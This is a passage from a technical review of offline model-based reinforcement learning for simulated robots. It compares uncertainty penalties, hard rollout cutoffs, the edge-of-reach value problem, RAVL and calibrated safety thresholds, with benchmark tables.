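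With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a 10 per cent chance of leaving adds 20 to the permitted shortfall. It doesn't matter when the policy leaves, because the proof drops the discount. If the best policy is certain to leave after 100 steps, this term is 200, compared with about 73 for the equivalent term in MOReL's theorem.

The algorithm counts the future as zero, whereas the theory subtracts the maximal penalty. If the step earns 1 and the future is worth 100, the theory gives 1 + 99 − 100 = 0 and the algorithm gives 1, so they nearly agree. If the step earns −1 and the future is worth −50, the theory gives −150.5 and the algorithm gives −1. In practice, Fang and colleagues also raise every negative next value to zero, so bad and neutral futures count the same even inside the trusted region.

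MC-ETM averaged 80.8 on the twelve walking datasets. MOBILE, which has the soft penalty but not the energy threshold, averaged 80.0. Fang and colleagues tuned both λ and δ for each dataset. They also removed each safeguard in turn on the three medium datasets.

| Robot | Both safeguards | Penalty only | Cut only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
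| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

Removing the cut lowered the average by about 7 points, and removing the penalty lowered it by about 29. With the cut alone, results also varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 21 on Hopper). Fang and colleagues conclude that the policy still exploits errors in ambiguous regions that the threshold does not exclude. This is direct evidence that a policy can still exploit model errors just inside a hard limit, although the test covers only three datasets and rollouts of at most five steps.

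They also checked whether high energy indicates large prediction errors. The correlation was 0.79 on HalfCheetah medium, but the unfamiliar examples were samples with added noise. A policy trained to maximize predicted reward may run into model errors that random noise does not reveal.

### Shorter rollouts for training the model itself

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, use a similar cut while training the dynamics model itself, before any policy learns from it. The model predicts up to 32 steps of a recorded run, feeding each prediction back in, and training reduces the difference between its predictions and the recording. Early in training, the later predictions are poor and take a lot of computation, so the rollout stops when the average disagreement between five output heads passes a threshold, though training always uses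 at least four steps.

Cutting rollouts short at this stage mainly saves computation. It does not guard against exploitation, because no policy is maximising reward yet. On data from a simulated ANYmal D robot, the method matched the accuracy of training with a fixed 32 steps while using about 72 per cent fewer rollout steps. Once training had converged, its error over 160-step predictions was 0.389, compared with 0.429 for the fixed length.

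Zymla and colleagues replayed the sequence of rollout lengths that had been set using the uncertainty estimate, this time without checking uncertainty, and accuracy was the same to within the variation between runs. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them, not from checking uncertainty during the run.

They then trained policies in the finished models with the MOPO-PPO method that Li and colleagues used. Training the model adaptively made no clear difference to the policies. With either kind of model, the gap between imagined and simulated reward shrank as λ increased.

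## What happened when the learned model was replaced by a perfect one

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) generated the rollouts in the real simulator instead of a learned model, and performance collapsed on most of the datasets they tried. A perfect model should have given MOPO and MOReL their best results, because the guarantees for these methods tighten as the model improves.

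The rest of the method stayed the same. Rollouts still started from recorded states and stopped after a few steps, and SAC still learned from the results. But a perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become zero. Each method then becomes MBPO without a safeguard, so Sims and colleagues use one set of runs to represent every method with such a penalty. The table compares these runs with MOBILE on a learned model.

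| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty left, true model |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

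The average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. One of the HalfCheetah scores is probably a misprint, since the same 72.2 appears twice with the same standard deviation, and Sims and colleagues report a 7 per cent drop on the medium dataset, while the drop calculated from these scores is 3 per cent. Either way, HalfCheetah scores fell only a little on those two datasets.

On Walker2d medium-expert, they also blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the blend became more accurate, even though they retuned λ over values from 1 to 200.

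### States that only the last step can reach

The cause is the cut at the end of each rollout. For example, a robot might move along a line of positions numbered from 0 upwards, going one position left or right with each action. The dataset covers positions 0 to 2, and every rollout lasts three steps.

| Position | Earliest step at which a rollout can get there | Does training update Q there? | Do other updates use Q there? |
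|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Start | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 6 and above | Never | No | No |

Each update corrects Q at the state s where the robot acted, using Q at the next state s′. Training can therefore correct Q at a position only if some rollout takes an action there. A rollout can reach position 5 only on its third and last step, so it never acts from there, and position 5 appears in the data only as s′. Some rollouts end at position 4, but others continue from it, so training can correct Q there.

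Sims and colleagues call position 5 an edge-of-reach state because some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach it earlier. More rollouts of the same length from the same starting states would not help.

Suppose position 5 is really worth 10, but the network's untrained estimate is 50. The estimated value of moving right is then too high by 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 at position 4, by 39.2 at position 3 and by 38.8 at position 2. The policy learns to move right, and nothing corrects the error because each rollout stops as soon as it reaches position 5.

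If the learner kept a separate number for each position, the error at position 5 would stay at 40. With a neural network, the error can grow, because raising Q at position 4 also changes the estimate at position 5. If an increase of 1 at position 4 adds 1.02 at position 5, each round of updates multiplies the error by 0.99 × 1.02, or about 1.01. After about 1,900 rounds, the error is 100 million times larger.

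Rollout length may partly explain why performance dropped less on HalfCheetah. With one-step rollouts, nearly every next state outside the data is edge-of-reach. In the settings that Sims and colleagues list for their own method, all the HalfCheetah rollouts in this comparison last five steps, and all the Hopper and Walker2d rollouts last one. If the runs without a penalty used the same lengths, performance collapsed on the two robots with the shorter rollouts.

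In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020) had already argued that updating real states towards the values of simulated ones can mislead a policy. They were concerned with errors in the model, but in the perfect-model experiment the robot could really reach the simulated states, and only the values of those states are wrong.

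### Correcting the values in a toy environment

Sims and colleagues tested the explanation in a simple environment where they could calculate the correct values. The state is a point on a plane, each action shifts the point, and the reward depends on the point's position. The model is again perfect, and its rollouts start in a central square and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30.

Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to favor states and actions it had not tried, whose estimated values were too high, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states. Q-values grew without limit and performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point on the edge, regardless of the reward.

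They then repeated the training but inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states. The correction affected only 0.4 per cent of the states over training, and the policy learned successfully. Since the model, the rollout length and the learning algorithm stayed the same, the wrong values at the edge must have caused the failure in this environment.

### Ordinary rewards and enormous values

The evidence from D4RL is less direct. Without a penalty, training on a learned model also failed on Walker2d medium-expert, and the Q-values passed 10¹⁰. If the policy had reached such values by exploiting the model, the model would have had to predict a reward of about 10⁸ at every step, given γ = 0.99.

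Sims and colleagues checked the rewards in the imagined rollouts on three datasets.

| Dataset | Average reward in the learned model | Average reward under the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A reward of 5 for ever is worth 500, so these rewards cannot account for the explosion.

Ordinary model exploitation could still occur while the rewards look normal. In the earlier example of a wrongly predicted landing, an imagined Walker2d would continue to collect about 4 per step, and the value of the fall would be too high by almost 400. That error is tiny beside 10¹⁰ but large enough to make the policy choose the fall. The reward check therefore rules out model exploitation as the source of the explosion, but not as a smaller problem.

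### RAVL

Sims and colleagues propose RAVL (reach-aware value learning) as a remedy. It trains its Q networks towards the same target as SAC-N, which uses the lowest of their predictions for the next state, and adds EDAC's diversity term. It has no penalty for model uncertainty. SAC's usual minimum over two networks had not prevented the collapse. RAVL used 10 networks, or 30 on Hopper medium-expert, and using more networks puts the minimum further below the mean, like a confidence bound with a larger β.

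The minimum has a different effect here than in SAC-N. SAC-N learns from actions that an older policy chose, so its networks disagree about any action that policy would have avoided. In RAVL's imagined data, the current policy chose the actions, so an action it prefers in a familiar state is usually familiar too. RAVL's networks disagree mainly about states where the policy has not acted in any rollout. In the toy environment, they disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere. The policy can therefore move further from the recorded behaviour before the minimum penalises it.

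The next table averages the scores for each robot over the same three datasets as before.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty left, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

RAVL did not collapse when a perfect model replaced the learned one, and its average score rose by only about two points. Errors in the learned model therefore seem to have lowered its scores only slightly on these datasets. Across all twelve walking datasets, including the random ones, RAVL averaged 77.3 with learned models, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC, which has no dynamics model.

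The comparison with a perfect model favours RAVL somewhat. Sims and colleagues retuned the weight on RAVL's diversity term for the perfect model, and on the three Walker2d datasets it rose from 1–10 to 100–200. The method without a penalty had no equivalent setting to tune, because its λ multiplied zero. They describe RAVL as insensitive to the diversity weight, but on HalfCheetah medium-replay the score ranged from 61.7 to 74.9 as they varied it. A hospital whose model had improved might therefore have to retune RAVL without a simulator to tune it in.

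### Did earlier penalties work by accident?

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked by accident. A model is usually less certain about states far from the data, and edge-of-reach states also tend to be far from the data. Subtracting model uncertainty from the reward therefore also discourages the policy from going to edge-of-reach states, even if the model's predictions are accurate.

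RAVL's scores with learned models support this, since they came close to MOBILE's without any penalty for model uncertainty. Two results from the previous section also fit this. MOPO with TATU did far worse with one-step rollouts than with longer ones, and MoMo without its penalty on next values did worse with cut rollouts than with none.

The direct evidence is weaker. Sims and colleagues measured the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's Q networks, and found 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. Squaring these figures, one quantity accounts for between 7 and 24 per cent of the variation in the other. Much of MOPO's penalty therefore falls where RAVL would not penalise.

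The main comparison also changes two things at once, because making the model perfect removes the penalty as well. Separating the two effects would require comparing learned and perfect models, both without a penalty, on all nine datasets. If the scores were equally bad, model errors would hardly matter. Sims and colleagues plot the learned model without a penalty for Walker2d medium-expert, where it does fail, and report similar trends on other datasets. But learned models without a penalty don't always do so badly. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, MBPO, which has no penalty, beat MOPO on an earlier version of Hopper medium-expert.

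The edge-of-reach problem cannot explain all the evidence of model exploitation. When Kidambi and colleagues trained a policy on Hopper without a halt state, its return was higher in the learned model than in the real environment. The return in the model was the sum of imagined rewards over long rollouts, so an untrained Q-value where a rollout is cut off cannot have inflated it.

Sims and colleagues accept part of this. They note that edge-of-reach effects dominate on the main offline benchmarks because the models there are highly accurate. They add that the two problems could occur together elsewhere. In their own tests where the program sees images instead of joint angles, they kept a penalty on model uncertainty alongside RAVL because it improved the scores.

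The perfect-model experiment shows that the penalties had a second, unintended effect that short rollouts made necessary. Whether the intended effect also matters depends on the model's accuracy. On D4RL it seems to matter little for methods with short rollouts, so high scores there are weak evidence that a penalty can control a bad model.

### Which methods have this problem

An edge-of-reach state does harm only if the learner bootstraps from it. Sims and colleagues exempt steps that end the episode, because the target for such a step doesn't use Q at the next state. If the third step in the line example ended the episode, position 5 could not inflate any value estimates, but the policy would become too conservative.

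Jackson and colleagues note that earlier model-based methods take the rule for when an episode ends from the real task, so a fall correctly gets a future value of zero. This does not protect the robots enough, since performance still collapsed most on Hopper and Walker2d, the robots that can fall. The rule does not cover rollouts that stop at the length limit while the robot is still upright.

MOReL avoids most of the problem because its halt state has a fixed value and its rollouts are so long that less than 2 per cent of an error in Q at the end carries back to the start. Sims and colleagues include MOReL among the methods that fail, because its uncertainty also becomes zero under a perfect model. However, they ran a procedure with short rollouts and SAC, and MOReL uses neither. With a perfect model, MOReL would train in something close to the real environment, and their result does not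 show that this fails.

MC-ETM is only partly protected. Fang and colleagues show that its energy cut is equivalent to a halt state with a reward of zero, so steps that cross the energy threshold do not bootstrap. Rollouts that stay below the threshold stop after at most five steps and do bootstrap. As the model improves, fewer rollouts should cross the threshold, so more would end at the length limit. TATU has the same weakness, since its uncertainty total stays at zero under a perfect model.

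Sims and colleagues also say that COMBO and RAMBO fail as models improve, but their argument about vanishing penalties doesn't establish this. COMBO's penalty doesn't depend on an uncertainty estimate, so it need not vanish. RAMBO would still make its model pessimistic even if it started from a perfect one.

A designer who knew the model was perfect could run it for longer. But offline, nobody knows how good the model is, and a designer who improves it but keeps the old rollout length may see the policy get worse.

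### Later tests

No other group appears to have repeated the perfect-model experiment on D4RL. Ni and colleagues provide partial support with learned models. When they removed the penalty, short rollouts led to severe overestimation, and rollouts of several hundred steps reduced it.

The closest parallel with a perfect model comes from online learning. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) trained MBPO with one-step rollouts on two collections of simulated robot tasks. MBPO beat SAC on OpenAI Gym, which includes the D4RL robots. But on six of fifteen harder tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC learned normally.

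They then gave MBPO a perfect model on six of the Control Suite tasks. The policy improved where it had failed completely with the learned model, although on four of the six tasks it still did not consistently learn as fast as SAC. A perfect model helped here, whereas in the offline experiment performance collapsed with one. One likely reason is that an online learner acts in the real environment. If its policy heads for a state with an inflated value, the learner eventually reaches that state, records what happens and can start later rollouts from there.

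Learned models are also less accurate on the Control Suite than on D4RL's tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured prediction error on the model's training data, as a percentage of the size of the correct answer. The error settled well below 25 per cent on the Gym tasks, but above 25 per cent on the Control Suite tasks where MBPO failed, and above 100 per cent on the two with a hopping robot.

A follow-up by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced the failures to the way the model learns. One network predicts both the change in state and the reward, and when their scales differ greatly, it learns the reward poorly. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, it predicted rewards close to zero for steps whose true rewards were much higher. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also made its predictions more uncertain. Rescaling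 the targets and predicting the next state directly fixed both problems, and MBPO then beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had failed.

They found the same failures in two methods derived from MBPO that use uncertainty to filter, penalise or reject imagined steps, and the same repair restored their performance. Lowering values further could not have corrected rewards that were already too low. The model's errors on these tasks were large, and neither uncertainty-based method could compensate for them.

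## Do hard limits catch the errors that the uncertainty estimate misses?

Soft penalties and hard limits can use the same uncertainty estimate, u. A small example with known errors shows what changes when one replaces the other. A policy chooses a number x between 0 and 1, where 0 repeats the recorded behaviour and larger values move further away from it. The model predicts a reward of x, but the true reward is x − 2x². The uncertainty estimate is u = x², so the model overstates the reward by exactly 2u. The true reward is highest at x = 0.25, where it is 0.125.

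Under a soft penalty, the policy maximises x − λx², so it picks x = 1/(2λ). Under a threshold τ on x², the predicted reward x keeps rising until the limit, so the policy picks x = √τ.

| Rule | x chosen | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 |
| λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| λ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| λ = 3 | 0.167 | 0.111 |
| τ = 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.72 |
| τ = 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With τ = 0.81, the policy goes to the limit, where the model's error is the largest that the rule allows. But a weak penalty fails in the same way. For any λ of at least 0.5, a threshold of 1/(4λ²) gives the same x as the penalty, so for this single choice only the strength of the rule matters.

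The rules differ once a single setting must serve several states. Suppose the model predicts 3x in a second state, again with u = x². The next table compares the two best settings from the first state when the error in the second state is 2u, as before, or 8u.

| True reward in the second state | Best possible | λ = 2 | τ = 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x − 2x² | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| 3x − 8x² | 0.281 | −2.25 | 0.25 |

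If the error is always the same multiple of u, a soft penalty with the right λ is best everywhere, because it lets the policy take more risk where there is more to gain, which no threshold can do. If the multiple varies, the soft penalty can let the policy take far too much risk, while the threshold still holds it at x = 0.25. The soft penalty therefore depends on u having the right scale, while the threshold depends only on u putting transitions on the correct side of τ.

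### A blind spot in the example

Both of the best settings fail if the first state has one more option, with a predicted reward of 2, a true reward of −5 and an uncertainty of 0.01. The penalty with λ = 2 only lowers the option's predicted reward to 1.98, and the limit τ = 0.0625 allows it, so in either case the policy takes it and receives −5.

A stricter setting can exclude the option, but it makes the ordinary choice of x worse. The table also shows what happens if the blind spot's uncertainty is lower.

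| Uncertainty at the blind spot | λ needed | Share of best reward left | τ needed | Share of best reward left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 200 | 2% | Just under 0.01 | 64% |
| 0.0001 | About 20,000 | 0.02% | Just under 0.0001 | 8% |
| 0 | None works | – | None works | – |

The hard threshold needs much less tightening than the soft penalty here because it doesn't depend on the size of the predicted reward. The penalty has to cancel that reward, so if the model predicted 20 instead of 2, the penalty weight λ would have to be ten times larger, while the threshold τ could stay the same. This advantage shrinks as the estimated uncertainty in the blind spot falls, and disappears when the estimate is zero.

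The limitation applies to any rule based only on u, whether it is a straight line, a curve or a step, because the rule treats transitions with the same u identically. A threshold low enough to stop a blind spot also stops every accurate transition whose u is as high or higher. Moving τ therefore trades missed errors against false alarms. Reducing both requires a better uncertainty estimate or other information.

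A halt state doesn't change this. It makes the consequences of an alarm more severe, but in a blind spot there is no alarm.

### Detectors tested on policies that exploit the model

The frequency of such errors depends on how well u ranks transitions by their true error. Lu and colleagues ran their rank-correlation test on MOReL's measure and several others. The table compares the results on recorded data that the model had not seen with those on imagined steps from the policies that exploited the model most.

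| Measure of uncertainty | HalfCheetah, recorded | HalfCheetah, exploiting | Hopper, recorded | Hopper, exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MOPO's largest predicted spread | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| One member's divergence from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The score of the best measure on HalfCheetah fell from 0.82 to 0.61, and the score of MOReL's measure fell by a similar amount. On Hopper, none of the three measures scored worse. A test on ordinary recorded data therefore sometimes overstates how well a detector works once a policy has been trained on the model.

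A threshold only needs the uncertainty estimate to pick out the few very large errors. For the worst 1 per cent of errors, the ensemble's standard deviation had an average precision (the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over possible thresholds) of 0.25, about the same as MOReL's measure. Random alarms would score about 0.01. Suppose 100 steps in 10,000 are very bad and a threshold catches 50 of them with a precision of 0.25. It also stops 150 steps that are not very bad, and it misses the other 50 that are. The detector is useful, but a policy could still reach many errors below the threshold.

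Even these figures may be optimistic. Lu and colleagues trained the policies without a penalty or a threshold, so training rewarded exploiting the model's errors but did not favor errors with low u. Training with either safeguard does both. The winner's curse then applies to the detector as well as to the model, and the correlation could fall further. Measuring this would require repeating the test on policies trained with the safeguard.

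Lu and colleagues also checked whether u rises with the distance from each imagined step to the nearest step in the training data. It tracked distance less reliably than prediction error. Average precision was 0.38 for identifying the furthest 10 per cent of steps, compared with 0.55 for the 10 per cent with the largest prediction errors. Some steps far from the data had low u. One known reason is that a network can map very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation, so later layers can barely distinguish an unfamiliar state from a familiar one.

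A model's high certainty can be justified even far from its training data. In one Hopper rollout, the model predicted accurately in states unlike any in its training data, and Lu and colleagues suggest that such steps may explain why model-based methods do well. But the same rollout contained a large error at a step that closely resembled the training data. Distance from the training data can be wrong about a prediction's accuracy when disagreement is right, and vice versa.

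### A tuned soft penalty against MOReL

Lu and colleagues then ran an automatic search over four settings of a MOPO-like method: the uncertainty measure, λ, the rollout length (up to 50 steps) and the number of models. The table shows their scores and those that Kidambi and colleagues published for MOReL, averaged over the four D4RL datasets for each robot.

| Robot | MOPO, original settings | Soft penalty, tuned | MOReL |
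|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 49.9 | 59.9 | 40.3 |
| Hopper | 28.3 | 69.5 | 87.8 |
| Walker2d | 24.3 | 66.1 | 65.1 |
| All | 34.2 | 65.2 | 64.4 |

Overall, the tuned soft penalty and the halt rule score about the same. MOReL, which uses the halt rule, leads by 18 points on Hopper, where the newer version of D4RL may have helped it, and the soft penalty leads by 20 points on HalfCheetah. The scores show that MOPO's earlier deficit was not an inevitable result of using a soft penalty. They don't show which rule is better, because the two methods also use different training algorithms.

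The search took about 200 hours on a graphics processor for each dataset. A single configuration for all twelve datasets, with 20-step rollouts and an automatically adjusted λ, averaged 49.0. About half of the improvement over MOPO therefore required tuning each dataset separately. Lu and colleagues hope that methods for evaluating policies offline will allow tuning without querying the real environment.

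The most striking settings found by the search combined long rollouts with a heavy penalty. The score rose from 17.3 to 69.3 on Hopper medium, with 42 steps and λ = 37, and from 24.9 to 105.8 on Hopper medium-expert, with 43 steps and λ = 39. But four other datasets did best with long rollouts and λ below 5, and the remaining six did best with rollouts of at most 14 steps. Longer rollouts also reduce the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues later described, so some of the gain may have come from better Q-values rather than a better use of uncertainty.

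The search also shows how much a soft penalty depends on the scale of u. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so the two rank uncertain steps in almost the same order, and a threshold on one has a close equivalent on the other. But they performed very differently as penalties. On Hopper, standard deviation reached a high score in the search and variance never did, while on HalfCheetah variance brought significant gains.

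Fang and colleagues' test of MC-ETM is still the closest to a controlled comparison, and in it the penalty alone did better than the cut alone. The test used short rollouts, so it doesn't show whether a hard limit helps more in long ones.

### When the order is right and the scale is wrong

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested the uncertainty estimate, u, that Li and colleagues used to train walking robots. Singh used their released model and data and also rebuilt the model. Li and colleagues trained their policies in 100-step rollouts. At that length, the rank correlation between u and the true error was 0.90, so u ranked the errors very well.

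The uncertainty estimate, σ, was poorly scaled. If σ were accurate and the errors normally distributed, 68 per cent of errors should be no larger than σ, but at 100 steps only 4.6 per cent were. With normally distributed errors, that would make σ about 17 times too small.

Singh found several causes. One, mentioned earlier, is that the five output heads share one network. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that language reward models may have a similar weakness when they start from one pretrained model. The released code also feeds the average of the five predictions back to every head at each step. This removes the differences that would otherwise build up between the heads, while their shared error keeps growing. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33 per cent, which would still leave σ about 2.3 times too small.

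The factor by which u underestimates the error grows along the rollout, so rescaling λ or τ can't correct for it as it could for a constant factor. If u were 2 times too small at the first step and 17 times too small at the last, a λ that suited the last step would be more than 8 times too large at the first. A threshold has the same problem, because the same u corresponds to a much larger error late in the rollout than early on.

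Singh also tried a separate correction for each forecast length, fitted on nine recorded episodes and tested on the tenth. For the released model, this restored the expected 68 per cent coverage within 1σ but not the expected 95 per cent within 2σ. Very large errors remained more common than the corrected estimate implied, and a policy gains most from exploiting those errors.

All of this evidence comes from one author, one robot and one gait. Singh trained no policy, so his results don't show how much the wrong scale harms one, and Li and colleagues did get good walking from the same estimate with λ = 1.0. Singh also found that their code uses the standard deviation for u, although their paper defines it as a variance. The first author confirmed to him that the standard deviation was intended. With λ = 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore gives a penalty of 0.1 rather than 0.01.

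### When the warning stops but the error remains

In some models, the uncertainty estimate u returns to normal after a mistake. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress each camera image into a short internal code and predict the next code. They trained such models on four simulated tasks, added an ensemble of five predictors to measure disagreement, and started 50-step rollouts from the most uncertain states they had found.

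For comparison, Berger and colleagues also tested an ensemble that predicts joint angles and speeds on HalfCheetah. It became unstable in such a rollout, and its uncertainty stayed high. In the image-based models, the imagined codes moved back towards familiar regions, and uncertainty fell even though the real robot would have been somewhere else. If the familiar region had high rewards, the model overestimated the return. Berger and colleagues call part of this evidence qualitative because it rests on plots of individual rollouts, but it fits the wrongly predicted landing in the MOPO example.

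*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a simple example of the same behaviour. A simulated car must avoid an area that it never entered in the training data. When the model simulates the car driving in, the car's predicted position jumps to a safe place outside. That position looks ordinary, so a detector that examines only the predicted state is likely to miss the error. In a related test with this car, such a detector recognised 56 per cent of the unsafe states, while one that examined both the state and the action recognised 87 per cent.

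A hard limit helps with this kind of error if u is high during the jump. Exceeding the limit once removes all the later imagined rewards, which a single soft penalty doesn't do. With a limit on the running total of u, as in TATU, the total still includes the uncertainty from the jump after u falls. But if u stays below the limit during the jump, the later steps won't catch the error either.

### Calibrated thresholds

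Most of the thresholds so far came from trial and error. Conformal prediction sets a threshold from held-out examples instead, so that a new example from the same source will exceed it with at most a chosen probability. Seo and colleagues use it to calibrate a limit on a world model's uncertainty in three steps:

1. For each held-out recording, find the level that u exceeds on only a small share of steps, such as 10 per cent.
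2. Sort these levels from lowest to highest.
3. With 99 recordings and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, take the 95th level as the threshold.

A new recording from the same source then has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying below the threshold on 90 per cent of its steps. The method requires no simulator and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Zymla and colleagues also base their limit on measured disagreement. They set it at the end of a warm-up period, using the median disagreement at a chosen forecast step, but their method has no such guarantee.

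The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed errors, because nobody has labelled examples of the situations missing from the data. Seo and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only data like the recordings, and that predictions can be wrong even on such data.

Their system treats any imagined transition with uncertainty above the threshold as a failure, like a collision. It learns how close the robot would come to a failure even if the robot acted as safely as it could. If the next planned action looks too dangerous, a fallback policy takes over. They trained the fallback policy inside the world model, so it had some opportunity to exploit model errors where the uncertainty estimate stayed below the threshold.

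In the car example, they also moved the calibrated threshold up and down by 0.3.

| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% |

Setting the threshold too high did far more damage than setting it too low. The calibrated value was close to a sharp drop, which suggests that a modest change in the scale of u between calibration and use could matter a lot.

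On a harder task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and a limit on u | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and a limit on a cruder estimate | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Adding the limit on u cut failures by a third, but one attempt in five still failed. The cruder estimate, which Seo and colleagues argue mixes lack of data with randomness, led to slightly fewer failures but more than three times as many unfinished attempts. Compared with it, the better estimate reduced over-conservatism but not failures.

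### Calibration after a policy has been chosen

A calibrated threshold loses its guarantee once it is used to choose a policy during training. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that the guarantee holds for a policy fixed in advance. Picking the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk the calibration data happen to understate.

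Suppose the test wrongly passes an unsafe policy 5 per cent of the time. If it checks 100 unsafe policies and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Reinforcement learning compares far more than 100 policies, although the test's errors on them are not independent.

Prinster and colleagues propose a limit that doesn't rely on model uncertainty. They start with a policy known to be safe and cap how much more often the new policy may take any action. If the safe policy takes an action once in 1,000 decisions and the cap is 20, the new policy may take it at most about once in 50. In the worked example, an unrecognised blind spot with a reward of −5 would reduce the average reward by at most 0.1, whatever the value of u. To set the cap, they move from the safe policy towards the ambitious one and stop before the estimated risk on the safe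 policy's data becomes too high. Their proof accounts for choosing the cap this way.

The cap also excludes any action that the safe policy never takes, however good it might be. The method needs a policy whose risk is already acceptable and records of the harm that policy caused. It treats each decision as a separate round, but over many actions the ratios multiply. A policy that takes each action in a particular 100-step sequence 1.1 times as often as the safe policy makes that sequence about 14,000 times as likely. In the tests on medical questions and the design of biological sequences, the agent gives one answer or proposes one design at a time. Moderate caution sometimes improved the biological designs, because the agent wasted fewer trials on ones that could not work.

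Calibration can also set the scale of a soft penalty. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) adds such a penalty to IQL, which has no dynamics model. It measures one-step errors in the value estimates on held-out data, takes a high quantile of them and divides the ensemble's disagreement by it. A result above 1 means that the disagreement is large compared with the usual error on that task.

Some adjustment for the task seems necessary. With the same penalty weight of 1, the score on Walker2d medium was 77.4, 5 points lower than without this penalty, but the score on Hopper medium-replay was 13.7, 44 points lower. Leaving out the calibration reduced the Hopper score from 59.3 to 16.1. Each figure comes from a single training run. Upadhyay reports 101.6 elsewhere for the same dataset, so training runs or scoring methods seem to differ a lot.

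He also notes that the guarantee holds only at the time of calibration, since the value estimates keep changing during training. Dividing every u by the same number doesn't change their order, so if the blind spot had a lower u than the good actions before calibration, it still does afterwards.

### Information beyond disagreement

A rule needs some quantity other than u to separate two transitions with equal u. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) uses the average distance to the nearest recorded transitions as the penalty. Distance here is how much the predicted next state changes along a path between two points, so two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall can be far apart if the predicted next state changes between them. Tennenholtz and Mannor argue that ensembles and straight-line distances can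 both miss errors that this measure reflects.

Distance from the training data could reveal errors that the uncertainty estimate misses because all the members of an ensemble extrapolate wrongly in the same way. It would not reveal the error that Lu and colleagues found close to the training data. A rule that stops when either the distance or the uncertainty estimate is high would catch more errors than one measure alone, but it would also stop on the false alarms of both. The distance also depends on the learned model, so a policy could exploit errors in the distance.

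Real experience gives more direct evidence of a model's errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a safety filter that compares the model's predictions with what the robot then observes, updates its estimate of the model's error and plans for the worst case within that estimate. The paper reports that the filter was safer than existing methods in simulation and on hardware. Such a filter can respond to errors that an ensemble would miss because its members agree. However, it can respond only after predictions start to fail, which may be too late if the first mistake cannot be undone. An offline learner cannot use this evidence during training.

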